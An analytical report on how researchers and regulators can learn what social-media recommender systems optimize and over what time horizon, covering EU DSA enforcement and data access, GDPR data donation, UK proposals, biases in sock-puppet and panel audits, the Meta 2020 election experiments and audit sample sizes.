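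The Commission has begun to penalize companies whose assessments contain too little about their own services. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that the company had relied on general information about e-commerce. According to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026), Temu should have examined, among other things, whether its recommender promoted illegal products. A company could meet that standard by measuring what its recommender promotes, without disclosing the recommender's reward or the time span that reward covers.

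### One application for internal data

Vetted access under Article 40 is the most promising route for researchers. According to Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, it can cover personalized recommendation histories and internal documentation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025, sets out the detailed rules. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need each kind of data and how they will protect it.

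In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened when their team applied for TikTok data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that were hard to retrieve and nonpublic data such as reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

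The team applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the online portal opened. The Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion. TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. On February 19, 2026, Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on five of seven points. The team hadn't justified the data and time frames well enough, or shown that it met the security requirements. Its members worked full time at universities, but it failed to prove that they were researchers because it had sent documents that weren't in English or Irish, the only languages Coimisiún na Meán accepts.

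If the application had succeeded, Coimisiún na Meán would have sent TikTok a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that sets the date and conditions of access. TikTok could then have asked for changes on the grounds that it didn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The time limits for a contested request are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
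| Regulator decides whether to issue the request | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Company and regulator appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

These add up to about 33 weeks, before any extension or court case. The regulator can shorten the process by declining to take part in mediation. A company can't refuse access just because the data are commercially sensitive, but the regulator may impose stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work inside a secure computer system.

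Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's report of Weller's talk. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly attribute their own rejection to applying before the regulators had published guidance, so later applicants may do better.

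### Why viewing logs aren't enough

If an application succeeded and the researchers received a complete log of what a platform had served and how users had responded, they could describe the feed far more accurately than any sock-puppet study could. But many pairs of rewards and discount factors would still fit the log, so the researchers would also need training labels or test results.

Under the delegated act, researchers can request more than logs. Its examples include data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of its product on randomly chosen users. Companies must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks. If a codebook defined a training label like Pinterest's, that definition could by itself show whether the system was trained toward a long-term outcome.

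Test results would be more informative about the outer loop. If researchers obtained the records of 200 tests, minutes watched in the first two weeks and active users after three months would probably move in the same direction in most of them, so the company's decisions would fit either goal. The useful tests are those in which the two measures move in opposite directions, as they did at first when YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower. If there were 12 of these, and the company launched the version with more active users in 11, its staff were probably judging versions by retention. A company indifferent between the two measures would choose that version in at least 11 of the 12 tests only about 0.3% of the time. Researchers would still have to check whether a third measure, such as revenue, explained the choices.

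Nobody outside the companies has yet obtained such records through this route, and applicants face at least three obstacles. They must tie their request to a *systemic risk*, such as harm to minors or elections, and a long planning horizon alone doesn't count as one. An application about compulsive use would have a better chance. They must also describe data they have never seen, and Weller called the data catalogs that platforms must publish underdeveloped and superficial. Finally, the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean only predefined sets of aggregated and anonymized figures. A company that did so might hand over view counts but refuse to explain its training labels.

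Even a successful applicant can get only data the company already has. The delegated act doesn't let researchers make a company run a new experiment, so if it never compared a long-horizon version of its system with a myopic one, there would be no results to request.

### Enforcing access to public data

Article 40 also gives researchers access to a platform's publicly visible data, for which they apply to the platform rather than a regulator. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns's conference notes on Snurblog.

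The Commission has enforced this right more actively than vetted access. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the procedures too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. X's terms had prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's compliance plan (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

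The fine against X makes scraping by eligible researchers safer in Europe than in the United States. It helps much less with studies of planning horizons, because a feed personalized for one account isn't public, and the right to access public data doesn't clearly protect researchers who use fake accounts.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can ask a company about its recommender's objective instead of inferring it from the output. At the request of the Commission or the responsible national regulator, a company must explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its recommender, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The Commission could ask Meta, for example, which future events its models predict and how long its tests run. Article 69 also allows the Commission to inspect a company's premises and question staff about its algorithms,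 and Article 72 allows it to order access to databases and algorithms while monitoring compliance.

On July 10, 2026, five months after similar findings against TikTok, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations on Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission also alleges that Meta disregarded information about how much time minors spend on the apps at night, and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It drew on Meta's internal data and documents, and on Meta's answers to formal questions.

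This comes closer to the objective than most public findings, but still concerns a failure to assess risks. The announcement doesn't state what Meta's models maximize or over what period. Like the TikTok findings, these are preliminary, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls their legal basis "contestable".

The proposed remedies include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". A regulator can easily check whether autoplay is off, but the change to the recommender is harder to define. Suppose Meta stopped rewarding minutes watched and trained its models to predict whether users would return within seven days. Sessions might get shorter while the planning horizon got longer, and people might open the app more often. A regulator who measured only minutes per session could mistake this for compliance. The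 Commission would have to decide whether return visits count as engagement, then check the training labels.

The Commission may already hold the best information in Europe about how far ahead a platform's system optimizes, but it keeps most of its evidence confidential, so outsiders may learn little from any of this.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission has also designated ChatGPT under the DSA. Weller noted that the Commission classed it as a search engine because ChatGPT now includes search and the law has no category for large AI services. For the first time, a chatbot is subject to the DSA's risk assessments, audits, access for vetted researchers and the Commission's powers. Researchers could ask, for example, whether OpenAI had compared versions of ChatGPT by conversation length or by return visits.

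It is less clear how far these duties extend beyond search. The DSA's definition of a recommender system, which Meßmer and Degeling quote, covers automated systems that "an online platform" uses to suggest or rank information. A chatbot's reply to a goodbye doesn't obviously do either, and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine rather than a platform. The duty to state main parameters may therefore not apply to such a reply. The strictest rules don't apply to companion apps with fewer than 45 million European users, however much those apps pressure people to stay.

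### What a personal data request leaves out

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. Article 20, on portability, entitles them to receive the data they provided, in a machine-readable form, and to pass it on, for example to a researcher. Portability is the narrower right because regulators read it as covering what a service records about a user's activity, but not what the company infers from it.

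Most of the donation studies of TikTok, Uber and ChatGPT depended on these rights, and gaps in the exported data show how much companies control what it includes. TikTok's files left out viewing times, and Uber's temporarily omitted the passenger's fare. Even a perfect export would cover only one person's history, without the definition of a training label or the candidate videos that the ranker didn't select.

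Donors could also try asking for a company's predictions about them and for records of which test groups they were in, since both are arguably personal data. With enough of those group records, researchers could analyze the company's experiments. If a control group contained 10% of users, as TikTok's reportedly did, about 110 of 1,100 donors would be in it. That might be enough to compare how repetitive their feeds were, but not to compare retention. If about half of the donors returned the next day, a difference would have to be roughly ten percentage points to be statistically significant, while Kuaishou's engineers look for changes of 0.01%.

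The EDPB guidelines don't rule out that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, especially if the consequences are serious. Companies must give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. A user harmed by a feed might therefore be able to demand an explanation of what it optimizes, though a user whose feed has had no serious effect on them probably couldn't.

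### Britain's unfinished framework

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, so users there can also donate their data, but it has no working equivalent of vetted access. On September 9, 2026, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce published its final report on how to fill this gap. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded program, had set up the taskforce as an independent group. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes the taskforce's three proposals: clearer guidance on scraping public data, more standardized data donation, and a *statutory intermediary*, an independent body that would accredit researchers and manage their access to platform data.

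Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, describes current data donation as fragmented and largely retrospective. The taskforce wants it to become more continuous, which would help with studies of planning horizons. Volunteers could share their feeds while using an app and agree to follow assigned rules about when to return. Researchers could then run the return-visit audit on real accounts with real histories. But volunteers would sometimes break the rules, and the ranker would still have been trained mostly on other users' data.

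The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already allows the British government to create a framework for researchers' access to information about online safety. Boutopoulou notes that the government still has to decide how an intermediary would be governed, funded and built. The government has also said it expects Meta to give British users protections similar to those in its American settlement. Researchers could use donated viewing records to test a two-hour daily limit. But to find out whether Meta had responded by training its feed to bring teenagers back more often, they would need Meta's training labels and test results, which the British framework could still include.

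## How reliable the findings are across the cases

Regulators may eventually give researchers training labels and test results. For now, outsiders depend mostly on sock puppets, data donations and panels. Adding accounts or people reduces chance error in all three, but it doesn't reduce the bias that results if those accounts or people differ systematically from ordinary users.

### New accounts, single interests and scripts

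Most sock puppets are a few days old, have one interest and follow a script. On TikTok, a single interest can dominate the feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes six bots scripted to show an interest in gaming, which each watched between 1,676 and 3,031 videos in the summer of 2024. Gaming made up 53% to 66% of those videos. Vombatkere and colleagues estimated that 30% to 50% of TikTok's recommendations to real users exploit any of their known interests. The two measures differ, but a bot with one interest probably gets a much more concentrated feed than most people do.

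A script can also make a feed look less personal than it is. For example, Vombatkere and colleagues ran bots that behaved at random, and these bots received a smaller share of videos linked to their past activity than real users did. The direction of the error depends on the script, so researchers can't apply one standard correction to every audit.

On YouTube, the findings depend most on the choice of viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) cites a study of 915 real users, of whom 9.2% watched a video from an extreme channel. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations they followed led to such a video. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, about 36% of the sock puppets encountered at least one problematic channel. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different lists of channels and being recommended a video isn't the same as watching it. The puppets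 had also watched 100 political videos in a row, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn that such audits can assume viewing far more extreme than any real user's. Their own bots avoid this problem by replaying real users' histories.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* defends trained puppets as a compromise between untrained puppets, which give YouTube no history to personalize from, and real users, whose histories mix the recommendations with their own choices.

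The device is another source of error. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) notes that bots are far easier to run in a computer's browser than in a phone app, although most people use the app. The website can also delay a feed's response. In Boeker and Urman's TikTok audit, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), the site loaded about 30 posts in advance on every visit. TikTok chose those posts before the bot reacted to any of them, so a test of how quickly the feed responds should leave them out.

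Many of these errors matter less when researchers compare two similar accounts. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair with one minor and one adult who had the same interest. They found no sign that TikTok matched formal ads to the minors' interests. But it did match videos in which creators or brands promoted products without paying TikTok to distribute them, and this matching was five to eight times stronger than for formal ads shown to adults. Both accounts in a pair were equally new and equally narrow in their interests, so these features can't explain a difference between them. TikTok might still treat an account that a teenager has used for three years differently from these new accounts.

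### Who volunteers and what goes missing

The best evidence on how volunteers differ from other users comes from Facebook. In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, invited 14.6 million users to join a set of election studies. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. In one of the experiments, participants with an unchanged feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States.

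A bias like this could easily hide a small effect. Suppose there are equal numbers of light and heavy users, and a certain type of post fills 40% of light users' feeds and 60% of heavy users' feeds. The true average is 50%, but if heavy users make up 80% of donors, the researchers will find 56%, however many donors they recruit. They can correct this by giving light users more weight, as the Facebook researchers did using measures such as days active and number of friends. Weighting won't help if the heavy users who volunteer see different posts from those who don't.

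The method of donation affects who takes part. Clément Henin, a researcher who studies how to explain algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that browser extensions make the selection worse because only people who are keen on auditing install them. Extensions also require people to keep participating, and *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) lists keeping real users active as one of the main difficulties of such studies. This is a serious bias for research on planning horizons, since the people who drop out of the study may also be the ones who stop using the app.

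Zannettou and colleagues also found that donated files lose information over time because some of the videos they list disappear. Official research tools have the same problem. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares the posts shown to sock puppet accounts with those returned by TikTok's and Instagram's tools for researchers. The TikTok puppets ran from July to November 2024, and the researchers queried the tools between March and June 2025. Any post that someone had deleted or made private in the meantime counted as missing. If platforms remove harmful posts more often than others, late lookups will make a feed seem safer than it was.

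Panels record behavior as it happens, but often only on one device. The Nielsen panel behind the YouTube bot experiments covers only desktop browsing. In its data, someone who watches YouTube every day but uses a computer only on Mondays and Thursdays would seem to stay away for two or three days at a time. If a recommendation on Monday led them to keep watching on their phone on Tuesday, the panel would miss the effect that a long-horizon system optimizes for.

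Most panels also omit the recommendations that people ignored, so it is hard to tell whether a narrow viewing history reflects the recommender or the viewer. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who watches only dog videos even when Instagram suggests other things. To separate the two causes, researchers have to ask what the system would recommend if the user behaved differently. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that most existing measures of this kind cover a single step, so they can't capture how one recommendation changes a user's behavior and how that change affects later recommendations.

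### The 2020 election experiments

The outside academics in the 2020 studies had advantages that few outsiders get. Meta changed real users' feeds at random and supplied the data. The academics had the final say over the analysis and weren't paid, and Meta couldn't block publication. But Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Iyer reports that Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Even a large, well-run experiment can also go out of date while it is running.

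In the best-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some volunteers a chronological feed for three months, and those volunteers spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for some of their 23,377 participants (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). In a third experiment, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation (*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, July 2026).

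| Experiment | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | None significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources 36.2% of views, against 53.7% in the comparison group | None measurable on eight measures |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | About 70% less from untrustworthy sources | None measurable |

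The results on attitudes are fairly precise. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is three points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. They couldn't rule out smaller effects or effects that take years to appear. Participants with chronological feeds also saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

The main objection is that Meta changed the ranked feed, which served as the comparison, around the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, made partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share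 of news views in the ranked feed fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

As a rough estimate, suppose the changes lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% from November 3 onward, or for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without the changes, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the public doesn't know when most of the changes took effect.

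Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the results to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that they had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

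The argument has since widened. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes results hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used an internal Facebook classifier to estimate people's politics. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), project members González-Bailón and Lazer reject the charge that they gave Meta control over how they coded variables.

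Bagchi and colleagues are right that the experiment can't measure how much misinformation Facebook's usual feed filters out. Their objection is weaker against the results on attitudes, because if cutting untrustworthy content by 70% had no measurable effect, a further change of 24% in the comparison feed probably wouldn't have had one either.

The emergency measures may be more informative about Facebook's objective than the experiments. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who claimed the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. If so, the outer loop favored growth over a feed with less misinformation. The claim comes from internal documents and interviews, and outsiders couldn't have established it from the feed.

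Researchers later reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign and did find that ranking directly affects political hostility, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that this directly challenges the result of Guess and colleagues. But the X experiment targeted hostile and antidemocratic posts, whereas Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts and increased political ones, and the effects of those two changes might have canceled out.

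The X researchers also worked without the company's help, which platforms rarely give, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. Researchers could use the same technique to study planning horizons by randomly removing one type of post from volunteers' feeds and measuring how often the volunteers return. This would show whether those posts bring people back, which outsiders need to know before they can investigate whether the ranker favors them.

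### Repeating old audits

Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody will be able to replicate the Meta experiments, partly because the conditions that made the company willing to take part no longer exist. Sock-puppet audits are easier to repeat, but their results often change. In December 2021, Finnish researchers repeated The Wall Street Journal's TikTok experiment from that summer and didn't find the "rabbit hole" effect, according to AlgorithmWatch.

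Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to rerun two TikTok audits. Boeker and Urman's published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to the code for the other didn't work. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study. About one video in four was now an advertisement.

Some of the findings had changed too. Boeker and Urman had found a 35% overlap between the feeds of identical accounts, measured by shared hashtags, while Mosnar and colleagues found 10%. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new one watching a video had more effect.

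Such differences may not be due to a change in TikTok's algorithm. The available videos had changed, and Mosnar and colleagues had corrected flaws in the earlier methods. In some earlier tests, bots had watched the videos they were meant to be interested in for less time than the others. Because the earlier researchers hadn't published the videos their bots received, nobody can redo the original calculations to separate these causes.

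The new ranking of influences is also uncertain. It depends partly on changes of one or two percentage points in how similar two feeds were, with only one or two pairs of accounts per test. Another measure, the popularity of the videos shown, gave a different result. As TikTok learns someone's tastes, it should show them videos that are less popular. In tests where bots watched videos on chosen topics for longer, the average popularity of their videos fell by 70%, but it also fell by 64% for comparison accounts that had shown no particular interest. The effect of location is more convincing because it appeared in two measures of similarity, although its size varied greatly between them.

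### How many accounts does an audit need?

Small effects require surprisingly large audits. Suppose researchers want to know whether making accounts' return visits depend on item B raises B's share of the feed from 50% to 52%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (80% *power*). If every post were independent, the number needed in each group would be

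n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.52, this comes to about 10,000 posts.

But posts in the same feed aren't independent, because an account that has received many B items is likely to receive more. If the correlation between posts within an account is ρ and each account sees m posts, researchers must multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 posts per account and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 10.95. Each group then needs about 110,000 posts, or some 550 accounts.

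Running the accounts for longer hardly reduces the number needed. With 2,000 posts each, researchers would still need about 505 accounts per group, because posts beyond the first 200 add little new information about the account. A lower correlation would reduce the number much more. The differences among the six gaming bots on TikTok imply a ρ of about 0.014, which would cut the requirement to about 190 accounts. But those bots all followed one script, and accounts with varied habits would probably differ more.

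The X audit by Morosini and colleagues divided 1,120 accounts among four conditions and 14 personas. Under the assumptions of this example, comparing two conditions with 280 accounts each could reliably detect a shift of about three percentage points. For a single persona, with 20 accounts per condition, the shift would have to be more than ten points to be detected reliably. Rarer types of post, such as toxic ones, vary less, so smaller shifts would be detectable. The audit's mostly null results for age, gender and location are compatible with modest effects.

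Effects that appear only after months require much larger samples to detect. A feed supplies hundreds of posts per account, but whether a person is still active on day 60 is only one yes-or-no data point. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 10,000 people per group, and a rise from 50% to 50.1% about four million. Companies care about changes that small, and even Spotify couldn't directly measure the total effect of one recommendation with a sample of 2.56 million.

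Sock puppets don't avoid the problem, because platforms would probably suspend many of them before a long study ended. The company may also replace its ranker several times in six months, in which case the results would be an average over several systems.

### When the platform recognizes the auditor

Platforms that look for spammers' fake accounts also catch research accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots toward the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, TikTok banned bots so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. They suspect the cause was a faulty proxy service, which had placed some bots in the wrong country, so this isn't evidence that TikTok was targeting researchers.

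Researchers can see when a platform bans their accounts, but it would be harder to detect if the platform left the accounts open and showed them a milder feed. If it recognized every research account, researchers could not use the audit results to rule out anything it might be showing everyone else.

The evidence would be weaker if the platform recognized some of the audit accounts. Suppose the true difference between dependent and independent accounts is four percentage points, but the platform recognizes half of the accounts in each group and gives them all the same neutral feed. The measured difference falls to two points, and researchers need about four times as many accounts to detect it. But running more accounts from the same addresses might make them easier to recognize. A company that can't distinguish auditors from customers can pass an audit only by changing what its customers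 see.

Researchers sometimes register their plans in advance so that they can't choose a favorable analysis afterward, but this can also warn the company that it is being studied. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and could conceivably alter a feed to improve their image while researchers are studying it. They don't present evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against election misinformation. Researchers could reduce the risk by filing their plans privately and publishing them when the study ends.

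As with chatbot conversations, researchers could replay donated histories through sock puppets and check whether these receive milder recommendations than the donors did. Differences in date or device could also explain milder recommendations, however. The company also writes the export files, so donated data aren't fully independent of it.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. The main alternative is *white-box* access, which lets auditors examine the model itself. The paper's argument is strong for horizons, since many combinations of reward and discount factor produce the same behavior.

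White-box access might not be enough either. A trained ranker is a large set of numbers that convert a user's history into scores, and auditors can't necessarily tell from those numbers whether engineers trained it on the next click or on visits over the following 60 days. They would still need the training labels and the records of product tests. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley scientist who works on recommender systems, told AlgorithmWatch that even complete access doesn't settle how to conduct an audit or what its findings would cover.

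*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. With it, they can test the system that is running now without relying on a description of it. They can use the same method on any kind of model and repeat it easily. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong for personalized feeds, where each test changes the account's history and the platform may recognize the tester.

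Black-box tests are most useful for checking specific claims, such as whether X's feed behaves as its published formula implies. Without the formula, the results would be much harder to interpret, so internal records and black-box tests are more useful together than separately.

The ratings below reflect what each instrument can establish alone, assuming that researchers use it well.

| Instrument | What the system shows | What it optimizes | How far ahead |
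|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Good for similar accounts; uncertain for real users | Weak | Weak so far; a positive return-visit audit would be moderate evidence |
| Data donation | Good for donors, apart from missing fields | Weak | Weak; covers months but can't isolate causes |
| Panels | Weak, unless the software saves recommendations | Weak | Weak; records return visits but not their cause |
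| Experiments on real users' feeds | Good for the period studied | Moderate if they measure which content brings people back | Weak; few last long enough |
| Published code and formulas | Weak without user data | Good for the ranking formula | Moderate; may omit the reasons for the weights |
| Training labels and product-test records | Weak | Good | Good |
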